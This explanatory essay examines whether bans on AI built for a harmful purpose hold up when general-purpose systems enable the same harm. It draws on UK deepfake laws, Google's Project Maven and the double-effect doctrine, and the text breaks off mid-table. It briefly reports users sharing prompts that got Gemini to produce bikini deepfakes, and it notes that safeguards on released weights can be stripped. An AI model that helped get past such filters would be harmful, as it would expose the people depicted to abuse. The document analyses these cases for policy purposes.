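# Can restrictions on AI based on intended purpose survive foreseeable misuse?

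## What purpose-based restrictions are and how foreseeable misuse challenges them

A purpose-based restriction forbids people to make, supply or use something because of what it is for. Some laws and company policies on artificial intelligence ban AI whose main purpose is to do a certain harm, but permit general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks their makers did not individually choose. Some people will predictably use those general-purpose systems to do the same harm, so there is a dispute over whether this distinction makes sense.

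Image software shows the problem. Companies sell "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, examined 20 popular nudification websites and found that most explicitly offer to undress women rather than people in general. But some people use general image editors and chatbots for the same purpose. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the magazine WIRED found Reddit users swapping prompts that got Google's Gemini to put clothed women into bikinis. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), dated 12 January 2026, says users had made 20,000 or more sexualised images since 25 December with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On the same day, the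 UK technology secretary told MPs that the images circulating were illegal (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*).

The British government's response included a purpose-based restriction. In a letter summarised in MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026), Kendall promised to ban apps whose sole purpose is to make fake nudes without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that received the letter, doubted that such a ban would reach a multi-purpose tool like Grok, according to Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban*.

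### Rules about purpose, capability, effects and use

A legislator who wants fewer fake nudes can choose from at least four kinds of rule. The clauses below are invented examples, one of each kind.

| Rule about | Example clause | What decides a case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "No one may supply software whose principal purpose is to undress people in photographs." | The main thing the software is for |
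| Capability | "No one may supply software that can undress a person in a photograph." | What the software can do if somebody tries |
| Effects | "A supplier must withdraw any software with which people have made 1,000 such images." | What has happened |
| Use | "You may not use this software to undress a person without that person's consent." | What one user did |

The purpose clause covers the nudification app but not the image editor. The capability clause covers both, unless the editor's maker blocks such requests so well that nobody gets through. The effects clause could cover an editor with a hundred million customers but not an app with forty. The use clause restricts only the user, so both products stay on the market.

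Most AI companies rely on use restrictions in their terms of service. Davidson and colleagues compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. All five forbade illegal activity and endangering children, but they differed considerably on the rest. The weakness of these clauses is enforcement. xAI had said it would suspend people who used Grok to digitally undress others, but such images continued to appear.

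Rules based on capability have a different weakness, which is that lawmakers can seldom measure a dangerous ability directly. Instead they use a proxy, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a computing threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing to train and catch a harmless climate model. They recommend that regulators focus mainly on applications and consequences, and reserve technical thresholds for severe risks that other rules cannot practically address.

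Real statutes mix the types of restriction. The offence that Parliament eventually passed, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. This is a rule about purpose, though it no longer includes the word "sole". The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the thing to make such images without consent. This defence works like a safeguard duty, which requires reasonable steps against misuse whatever the supplier's purpose. So a general editor is not clearly outside the offence, and a supplier worried about being covered has a reason to build filters.

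### Whose purpose counts

A product's designer, seller, buyer and end user may each have a different purpose for it, so saying what it "is for" leaves open whose purpose is meant. Suppose a university group writes software that detects people in video to count pedestrians at crossings. A company packages it and sells it as a crowd-monitoring tool. A police force buys it to prevent crushes at football matches, and one officer uses it to follow a former partner around town.

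Philosophers of technology disagree about where an object's potential for harm lies. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) sorts their views into three. Determinists locate it in the object itself, and intentionalists in the aims of whoever uses the object. Social contextualists, including Hähnel, consider the relations between the people who pass the object on, as well as the object and the aims. The question is easy for hand grenades, which are clearly made as weapons, but hard for perception software. Hähnel gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify military targets or, after some adaptation, cancer cells. The algorithm is dual-use in both common senses of the term, because it has civilian and military uses as well as beneficial and harmful ones.

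One British Act contains two offences that differ on whose purpose counts. The offence covering fake intimate images depends on whether a reasonable person, having regard to all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for creating them. A reseller who advertises an ordinary editor as an undressing tool could therefore commit the offence even if the designer never intended that use. The companion offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, applies to anyone who possesses or supplies a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images. There, the purpose of whoever made or adapted the thing still counts after it changes hands.

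The test uses a reasonable person's view of what a product is for because sellers could easily evade a test based on their own descriptions. The seller's label is then only one circumstance among many. The online-safety charity SWGfL raised the problem of evasion with the government's earlier plan, which depended on an app's "primary purpose". It objected that a service could call nudification a feature and embed it among other tools. The EU's AI Act also addresses products that change hands. As Wang and colleagues explain, a company that changes the purpose of a system it has deployed takes on the provider's legal duties.

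### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable

An agent intends an effect when they aim at it, either as an end or as a means to an end. The seller of a nudification app may care only about subscriptions, but he earns them by producing fake nudes, so he intends the nudes as a means. An agent foresees an effect when they expect it without aiming at it. After reading WIRED's report, Google's managers could expect that some users would keep undressing people with Gemini, but nothing suggests that they wanted this. Foreseeable misuse is a wider category that covers harmful use, against the supplier's stated purpose, that a reasonable supplier would expect, whether or not the actual supplier considered it.

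Once a company learns of an effect, the effect is foreseen and not just foreseeable. That knowledge does not by itself make the effect intended, but the company would intend it if it came to depend on the extra traffic and kept the filters weak for that reason. The difference between foreseeing and intending a harm matters morally if the principle of double effect is sound, since that principle says it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it.

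Whether an effect is foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. Wang and colleagues argue that many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee, and that specific outcomes may stay unforeseeable even where the general area of use is predictable. That seems right, but it helps the supplier less than it might appear to. xAI could easily have predicted that some users would try to undress somebody, even though it could not have known which women they would choose.

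Misuse is different from harmful use that the supplier has authorised. If a defence ministry buys object-recognition software under a contract for guiding missiles, and the missiles kill people, nobody has misused the software, because the supplier agreed to that use. It cannot claim that the customer broke its rules. Whether an act counts as misuse therefore depends partly on what the supplier has chosen to forbid. Of the five sets of terms that Davidson and colleagues compared, only those of Anthropic and OpenAI had a category of clauses against developing weapons. The same lawful request might break one chatbot's terms but not another's. A supplier could also reduce its misuse figures by permitting more uses, without making anyone safer.

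### The challenge as an argument

The case against purpose-based bans is easier to judge when its steps are laid out.

1. What justifies banning a product built for harm is the harm that people do with it.
2. General-purpose systems predictably enable people to do the same harm.
3. If a harm justifies banning one product, it justifies banning any other product that predictably enables the same harm.
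4. So the ban should cover general-purpose systems as well, or it should lapse.

The third step is usually unstated. The words "or it should lapse" come from reversing it. If the harm does not justify banning the general editor, then it never justified banning the app.

The House of Lords debated something close to this on 2 March 2026, when it considered the offence concerning child abuse images. Baroness Kidron complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively created" to produce such images (Hansard, 2026). The explanatory statement to her new amendment, published by UK Parliament, states the second step almost word for word: the bill prohibits models designed for abuse images, but people can still make those images with general-purpose models. She asked for the providers of general-purpose models to assess this risk, not for Parliament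 to ban the models. Step 4 leaves out the option of such a safeguard duty. The government replied that the duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on internet platforms, and create legal uncertainty. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, asked what objective standard would be used to measure the assessments. The amendment lost by 145 votes to 121.

A defender of purpose-based bans can resist the argument at several points. Step 1 leaves out other grounds for a ban, such as the view that building something in order to harm people is wrong however much harm follows. Step 2 is a factual claim that depends on how good the safeguards are. Step 3 looks weakest. Banning the nudification app deprives the public of very little, while banning the editor would also prevent its other uses, so the same harm can justify one ban and not the other. But this reply treats purpose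 as a proxy for having little other value, and that proxy can be wrong for a particular product.

### Four complaints

A rule that bans apps built to digitally undress people but permits general image editors does not contradict itself, although that is one objection to such bans. A rule contradicts itself if it forbids and permits the same act. This one distinguishes the two products by the purpose they were built for, even though both can be used for the same harm. Contradiction is a risk only if whoever made the rule has also promised something broader, such as never contributing to the harm at all.

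The indeterminacy complaint is that nobody can apply the rule, because products have several purposes, the purpose belongs to several people, or those people lie about it. Onwurah's doubt about Grok was partly about indeterminacy.

A critic may accept that the rule is consistent and clear but still see no moral reason for it. The woman in the fake photograph is harmed just as much if the software that made it is also good at removing red-eye, so the critic may ask why the supplier's aim should matter. Philosophers have tried to answer this with the doctrine of double effect and with accounts of complicity, which is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits.

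The remaining complaint is that the rule is ineffective at preventing the harm, because people who lose the purpose-built tool turn to a general one. SWGfL's objection combines ineffectiveness with indeterminacy. The elastic label lets the service escape the rule, and the harm, as the charity says, "remains identical".

Answering one complaint may not answer the others. A law against any software with "undress" in its name would be consistent and easy to apply, but it would prevent almost nothing, and no moral reason supports drawing the line there. A ban on every program capable of producing a nude image might prevent a great deal, but it would also outlaw much harmless software. The British reasonable-person test reduces indeterminacy by specifying what a jury must decide, but it cannot establish that the supplier's purpose deserves the weight the law gives it. A restriction can also have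 a good moral reason behind it and still be ineffective. It can be wrong for a company to sell a tool for abusing people even if every customer it turns away soon finds another tool.

### Why general-purpose AI sharpens the problem

Wang and colleagues compare AI to the telephone, which criminals use to plan robberies without the law holding its makers liable. But a telephone has an obvious main purpose, and so did most earlier AI. To build a system that screens tenants, a developer chose that task, collected examples of it and trained the system to reproduce the right answers. Anyone who inspected the training data could see the purpose. The developer of a large language model trains it to fill in missing words across enormous quantities of text, and the same process gives it the ability to draft contracts or write malicious code. No one chose these tasks one by one, so the developer can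 truthfully say that the system's principal purpose is nearly anything. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) concludes that the potential for misuse is high, because developers intend these systems to match or exceed people at any cognitive task a person can do on a computer, and those tasks include fraud and cyberattacks.

In another respect, makers of general systems have a weaker case than telephone makers for disclaiming what users do, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every request and can refuse some of them. Wang and colleagues cite this continuing control as one reason developers of general models should not escape responsibility for later harm. Developers have much less control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Ball notes that monitoring is then often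 infeasible and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

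## Google's ban on AI whose principal purpose is injury, and Project Maven

In June 2018 Google adopted a purpose-based restriction as company policy, promising not to build weapons or any other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people. Thousands of its employees had been protesting against a contract to supply object-recognition software to the US Defense Department. The promise is hard to apply to that software, because whether its purpose was to injure people depends on how much of the surrounding military operation one considers.

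### The drone contract

The Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. Its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. At times they watched as little as 4 per cent, the journalist Katrina Manson said in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, a 2026 interview with The Verge republished by techyes. Maven's software searched the footage frame by frame for up to 38 categories of objects, including vehicles, and marked them on the analyst's screen. It also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places.

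Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project day to day, badly wanted Google to work on it. Manson, who has written a history of Maven, recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Cukor made no progress with the company's AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, and ended up with Google Cloud, which rents out computing and was looking for customers. Cukor hoped it would supply the recognition algorithms and a map display, "a kind of Google Earth for war", showing where each object was and what else the military knew about it. Google signed in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018).

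The contract became public the following March, when Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the Pentagon had been using Maven against Islamic State since December. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing programming tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help the military recognise objects in footage that was not classified. The spokesperson said that people would review the images the software flagged, and that it was for "non-offensive uses only".

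"Non-offensive" could mean that the software doesn't fire weapons itself, or that nobody uses its output in an attack. The digital-rights group EFF doubted the second claim in April 2018. If it had read the public record correctly, the military would sometimes fire missiles at people or objects the system had flagged. Manson's reporting supports EFF's reading. When she asked one person whether Maven was meant to support offensive strikes, he answered "yeah, of course, it's not like we're doing it for kicks". She also found that many of the operators wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians.

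By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to The Washington Times (2018). The count later passed 4,000, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and about a dozen people resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google replied that most of the early signatories had signed before it could explain the project. The signatories thought that Google was responsible for the strikes even if the Pentagon chose every target. TechRepublic's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* quotes their letter: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

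On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not seek another Project Maven contract when the existing one ran out in 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the account excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Google published its principles six days later, so the ban on injurious technology did not decide whether the contract would be renewed.

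### What the clause forbade

Google's post *AI at Google: our principles* set out seven objectives and four kinds of application for which Google would not "design or deploy" AI. One was weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause "or directly facilitate injury to people".

Because of the word "principal", the ban did not cover technology for which injury is a minor purpose, such as a navigation system that mostly guides ambulances and occasionally guides artillery. Google did not specify whether its own purpose or the customer's counted, and it named no outside standard, such as the reasonable person in the British offence covering fake intimate images.

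The words "or implementation" extended the clause beyond purpose. Google did not define "implementation", but it most naturally means how somebody puts the technology to work. Suppose a company writes software to count cattle and then installs it in the guidance unit of a missile. The clause would cover that implementation because it is for injury, even if the company originally wrote the software for farmers. But "principal" presumably applies to "implementation" too, so the result depends on what counts as the technology. If it is a product with a million users, its principal implementation is whatever most of them do with it, regardless of a few violent customers, whereas if it is the version that one army has installed, its principal implementation is that army's use.

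The phrase "directly facilitate" extended the ban from technology that injures people to technology that helps someone injure them, but only if the help was direct. A computer that aims a gun is clearly covered, and the power supply to an airbase presumably is not. Google gave no guidance on how many human decisions must come between the software and the injury before the help stops being direct, and whether the ban covered Maven depends on that.

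The ban's last words, "injury to people", made no exception for lawful or defensive force. The ban therefore covered software for aiming at invading soldiers as well as at protesters, but not software for shooting down unmanned drones.

The document's other tests went beyond purpose. Another entry on the same list concerned expected effects. It ruled out technologies "likely to cause overall harm", and where the risk was material, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it. The seventh objective listed factors for judging likely uses, including how closely a technology was related to or "adaptable to a harmful use", whether it was unique or generally available, and whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. A product with an innocent purpose could therefore still fail because people could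 easily turn it to harm.

Google's list of forbidden applications came "in addition to" its objectives, so a project had to satisfy both. Large benefits could justify a risky product under the entry on overall harm, but not one whose principal purpose was injury. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher's report in Fortune that day was headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

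The broader tests did affect general-purpose systems. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes an internal review of two text-to-image models, Parti and Imagen. The reviewers saw that people could use them to make deepfakes and pornography, so Google blocked the models from depicting people, even in internal tests. After researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could recognise and block realistic ones, Google relaxed the rule to allow unrealistic people. It still declined to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. Although nobody thought abuse was Imagen's principal purpose, the review dealt with foreseeable misuse through the other parts of the document, which shows how a purpose-based restriction can work alongside a safeguard duty.

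### Maven at three levels of description

The same activity can have several true descriptions, some broader than others. A clerk who stamps a form may also be authorising a payment and bankrupting a rival firm. Maven has three such descriptions, and the injury clause applies differently to each.

Described most narrowly, Maven was a program that took a frame of video and output an object's position and a label such as "vehicle". A traffic authority could use a similar program to count cars, and academic vision researchers publish many of them. The clause would permit the program because labelling objects is not injuring people, although its adaptability to harmful use would count against it under the seventh objective. Google described Maven this way in its statement about open-source tools and flagged images.

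Maven can be described somewhat more broadly as a service for sorting surveillance footage, with the purpose of saving analysts' time. An analyst who sees a flagged truck might warn a convoy or nominate the truck as a target. Another might call off a strike because the software had detected people near the target. Some of these uses facilitate injury and others prevent it, so the clause probably permits the service, though the meaning of "directly" is open to argument. The separate entry on Google's list against surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" seems more relevant here.

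On the broadest description, Maven supported strikes by finding people and equipment to attack. The clause forbids that, because it is hard to think of anything, apart from the weapon itself, that facilitates injury more directly than finding the person to be injured. Replying that the strikes were meant to save American soldiers would not help Google, because the strikes would save them by injuring other people.

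All three descriptions are true, so anyone with an interest in the verdict has a reason to pick the convenient one. The US military later did something similar in Ukraine. Manson reports that American officers using Maven gave the Ukrainians the positions of Russian equipment and troops, including 267 on one day in 2022, but called them "points of interest" rather than "targets", which by the officers' definition had gone through a further process. The wording was meant to keep Russia from seeing the United States as a direct participant in the war. A related difficulty in philosophy, the closeness problem, is whether a person can intend an act without intending a harm that is almost inseparable from it.

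But evidence can guide the choice of level. The clause governed what Google would "design or deploy", so it is natural to judge what Google delivered, which the contract would show. If Google had only let the Pentagon download TensorFlow, as anyone can, the narrowest description would be fair. Manson's account suggests Google did much more, since Google Cloud had begun work on both the map display and the algorithms for drone video. EFF likewise inferred from the staff letter that Google was providing engineers and expertise. That looks like custom work, which puts Google at least at the level of the sorting service.

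The customer's statements are also evidence of the project's purpose. Conger and Cameron report that Cukor spoke at a technology conference about people and computers working together to help weapon systems detect objects. He was recruiting commercial partners at the time. Manson adds that Cukor put much of his effort into bypassing military intelligence and delivering AI directly to the people who run operations. If the software's output went to them, there were fewer decisions between labeling an object and firing a missile at it.

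Technical specifications can reveal purpose too. A buyer who wants to rescue stranded hikers will test whether the software finds people under trees, and won't care much whether it can tell a rifle from a spade. When the military tried Maven's algorithms in Somalia, one question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. That detail fits a strike programme and an effort to avoid shooting unarmed people equally well. A more decisive test is whether the Pentagon would have paid for Maven if it could never have used the results in a strike. The insider's remark about not doing it for kicks suggests it would not have.

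On this evidence, Maven as a whole is best described as a programme that supports strikes, while Google's part in it can fairly be described as a service for sorting footage. Whether the ban covers Google's work therefore depends on the words "or implementation". The Pentagon was putting that work into a programme for finding targets, which seems enough to bring it under the clause. Someone who gives great weight to the human review between the flag and the strike could reasonably disagree.

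Outsiders have trouble settling the matter because much of the evidence is secret. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy, and its budget is classified. Google was better placed than the public to apply the clause it wrote, because its managers could have read their own statement of work and asked the customer who would receive the output.

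### What Maven became

After Google left, Microsoft and Amazon took on more of the work on algorithms and computing, and Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for the display. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video with satellite images, radar, social media and dozens of other sources. It finds targets, matches them with weapons and guides the user through the remaining steps towards a strike. It now also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

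Maven has made targeting much faster. An official told Manson that the technology had raised the number of US targets from fewer than a hundred a day to a thousand, and to as many as five thousand with language models. In the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, people used to carry out six key steps in the process, but with Maven they carry out two, deciding to act and acting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. One was a girls' school that had once been part of a naval base, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The historian Kevin Baker blamed an out-of-date database and a system fast enough to make the error lethal. By his account, nobody had misused Maven, because the military was using it for the job it had bought it to do.

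The contract has also grown, from $480 million for Palantir's initial five-year deal in May 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a memo of 9 March 2026 ordered that the system become a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. This expansion raises the problem of levels again. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it was still unclear how far Maven would be a platform for sharing intelligence and how far it would become one for commanding forces, which he called "two fundamentally different things". In the latter case, the military would carry out its targeting on the platform itself, instead of only taking suggested targets from it for people to review.

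It would be unfair to judge Google's 2018 software by what other companies built afterwards, but Manson also found that Maven's staff were working from the beginning on putting AI aboard drones, and perhaps missiles. The protesters predicted the project's direction well, and Google had reason to foresee it too.

### The removal of the clause and Google's military work since

Google deleted all four entries on its list of forbidden AI applications on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. They also wrote that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies should work with governments that share their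 values to build AI that "supports national security". Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that a Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

The replacement, Google's *AI Principles*, commits the company to projects whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and to human oversight and other measures to align its work with international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika added that Google would still consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. Google therefore kept the test of expected effects and one of the 2018 factors but dropped the absolute prohibitions. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights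 called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and said Google should justify the change and detail the safeguards that would replace the old commitment. The criticism has force because a company that weighs benefits against risks in private can approve nearly any contract without visibly breaking its commitments.

Google's work for the Pentagon grew quickly after that. In July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each. Papers released after a lawsuit show that the contracts were for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). By June 2026 the Pentagon's Gemini-powered AI platform had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5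 million*).

The most disputed agreement dates from April 2026, when Google extended Gemini to the military's classified networks for any lawful government purpose. It mentions two uses, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that people do not adequately oversee, and says that Gemini "is not intended for" them and "should not be used for" them. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, complained publicly that Google could not veto uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Google used the language of purpose in 2018 to limit what it would build, but in this contract that language describes Google's intentions without restricting the customer.

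Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before it was final, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead. Several DeepMind researchers have since resigned or begun to leave, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said in October that Google seemed to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon was deploying its AI. If he is right, Google has given up an advantage it had over outsiders in 2018, when it could have found out what its software was for. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

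After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Why the clause failed

The clause was indeterminate rather than contradictory. It did not specify what counted as one technology or how directly a technology had to contribute to injury, so it did not settle whether Maven was covered. That was a defect, but there is little sign that Google deleted the clause because of it.

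Hassabis and Manyika did not complain that the clause was unworkable. The shift to general-purpose technology, which they pointed to, made the "principal purpose" part easier to comply with, because the principal purpose of a product like Gemini is plainly not to injure people. The 2018 clause would have permitted most of what the Pentagon's staff do with a chatbot. The words "or implementation" would have caused trouble only if the military built Gemini into its selection of targets, and ruling out that use is a drawback only for a company that wants to allow it.

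Of the reasons Google gave, national security is the one that fits its deletion of both the injury entry and the surveillance entry, because both could rule out work for armies and intelligence agencies. The vagueness of "principal purpose" would not explain why Google deleted the surveillance entry on the same day, since that entry referred to international norms instead. Google could also have repaired the vague wording, for instance by promising not to adapt a model for any customer who would use the output to choose people to attack.

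Google's response to staff protests supports the same explanation. In 2018, protests by several thousand staff made Maven too damaging to continue, and Google wrote a rule to match. By 2026, a smaller protest changed nothing, and rival companies had accepted similar terms. This is an inference about motives from public conduct, and unpublished discussions might complicate it. On the available evidence, Google dropped the clause because it no longer wanted the result the clause produced. Its withdrawal from the drone competition suggests that it still wants that result in some cases but prefers to decide them one at a time.

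## The bartender and the researcher: double effect applied to suppliers

Google's clause was vague, but even a precise ban on AI built for injury would need a moral justification. A company that builds software to help customers hurt people may contribute to no more injuries than one that sells ordinary software and expects a few customers to abuse it. The principle of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain why the supplier's aim should still matter. Philosophers developed it mainly for people who cause harm themselves, such as soldiers and surgeons, so it needs some adapting to fit suppliers, whose customers do the harm.

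### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, believed that a private person must never kill intentionally, which made it hard to explain why anyone may kill an attacker. Augustine had avoided the difficulty by rejecting private self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Aquinas's solution that one act can have both an intended effect and another that is "beside the intention". A defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is the other effect. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts wrongly despite his good aim.

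Later Catholic writers turned this into a general principle. In the traditional version, an act with a good effect and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
3. The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
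4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill nearby civilians. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Only the terror bomber uses the deaths as a means, which the third condition rules out. Some secular versions permit harm as a means, but require a stronger justification for it than for the same harm as a side effect.

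In her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke tests whether a harm is intended or a side effect by asking whether the person's intention would still be fulfilled if the harm didn't happen. She imagines that her brakes fail on a hill and that, to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, she swerves towards a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. If by luck she missed him, her intention would still be fulfilled, so hitting him is a side effect. The terror bomber intends harm because his plan fails if every civilian escapes unhurt. Uniacke's swerve must also be proportionate. She would not be justified in swerving into the pedestrian to spare a dog, and she should sound the horn if she has time.

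Foot (1967) points out in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that intention also affects what people do when the harm looks like not happening. She compares a judge who has an innocent man executed to pacify rioters with the driver of a runaway tram who steers towards one man instead of five. If the man on the track survives, the driver doesn't get down and kill him with a crowbar, but if the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him. The same comparison works for software. The seller of a nudification app that stopped producing nudes would treat that as a bug and fix it, whereas the maker of a general image editor would have nothing to fix if undressing requests stopped working.

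An unintended harm can still be inexcusable. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who distributed the same oil to create demand for graves. Only the gravediggers needed people to die, since the merchants would have been just as well off if every customer had survived. Foot says morality and the law would count both groups as murderers, because earning a living cannot justify killing people, whether one aims at the deaths or merely expects them.

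### The bartender's responsibility

Research that could help both doctors and makers of biological weapons looks like an obvious case of double effect. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, treats it as one, though he thinks the main task is weighing good effects against bad ones. A scientist who sets out to engineer a deadlier pathogen is easy to judge, but the decision is hard when a scientist wants to develop a vaccine and can foresee that the research could also help someone make a weapon.

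Uniacke argues that dual use is not a standard case of double effect, in which the harm is nearly certain, follows directly from the act, and cannot be avoided if the agent is to achieve the good effect. A researcher who publishes a method usually cannot say how likely misuse is, and harm follows only if someone else decides to misuse it. The uncertainty matters because fuller statements of the principle give less weight to a merely probable harm than to a certain one.

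She then asks whether double effect can apply when another person does the harm, and gives three examples. In the first, the pedestrian is in her path only because somebody jostles him into the road as she swerves. In the second, the Gestapo threaten to torture or kill a hostage unless she reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. She refuses, foreseeing the injury to the hostage without intending it. In the third, she takes a job as a bartender. She will be careful, but she will almost certainly serve somebody who then drives drunk and perhaps kills someone.

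The bartender is the closest to a supplier. If the driver kills someone, the death is an indirect result of her actions and depends on his choice, but she did something that enabled it. Refusing to talk, by contrast, gives the Gestapo no means of torture. The bartender's work is also a continuing activity, like running a product. The comparison fits a mass-market product even better than a single scientific paper. No one can predict whether a given paper will help a terrorist, but a company with a hundred million users can be nearly sure that some of them will abuse its software.

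Uniacke derives two conditions from these cases. A person is accountable for a harm that someone else brings about if, when she acts, she can reasonably foresee that the other person will do it, and if her act gives that person the means or the opportunity. Together the conditions are sufficient, but Uniacke does not claim that they are necessary, so she leaves open whether the woman who defies the Gestapo is also accountable. Being accountable means that the supplier must consider the harm when deciding what to do, and is to some degree culpable for it unless she has a justification or an excuse.

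The supplier must also try to prevent the harm if she can. Everyone has some duty to stop other people doing wrong, but Uniacke thinks the duty is stronger for someone who has provided the means. Uniacke also thinks the duty not to supply the means of harm is strong but not absolute. The bartender may therefore keep her job, but she should stop serving a customer who is drunk and holding his car keys. By the same reasoning, a software company may sell a general editor, but it must be able to justify selling it despite the abuse it expects, and it should block the abuse where it can. This gives the company a moral duty to provide safeguards, whether or not it has a bad purpose.

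The political philosopher Michael Walzer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. On that view, a supplier cannot excuse a missing filter merely by showing that it would lose some customers by adding one.

The two conditions make many suppliers accountable, but accountability in this sense only obliges a supplier to have a good justification. The electricity company that powers a nudification website can foresee that some customers will do harm, and it supplies something they need, but it has an excellent justification. A supplier is still accountable if its customers could have gone to a competitor. Uniacke notes that a bartender's drinks may be sufficient to make a customer drunk without being necessary, since he might have got drunk elsewhere. Competitors matter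 more when weighing the justification, because a refusal prevents no harm if the customer gets the same thing elsewhere.

Several suppliers can meet the conditions at once. The bioethicist Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that the idea of dual use should shift attention from researchers' intentions to who can notice a risk and act on it. Researchers, funders and governments each control a different stage, and in his view sharing responsibility among them does not diminish it. A bartender can look at each customer before pouring, but a researcher can't refuse particular readers once a paper is public, so most chances to prevent misuse come before publication.

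### The four conditions applied to three suppliers

Suppose three companies sell image software. The first sells a nudification app. The second sells a general image editor to the public. The third sells ordinary people-detection software, the kind used to count shoppers, to a militia that has announced it will hunt down villagers with it.

| Condition | Nudification app | General image editor | Detection software for the militia |
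|---|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral | No, unless one describes it merely as selling software | Yes | Only if one ignores who is buying |
| The supplier does not intend the harm and avoids it where possible | No | Yes, if it takes the precautions available | It may not intend the harm, but it could avoid it by refusing the sale |
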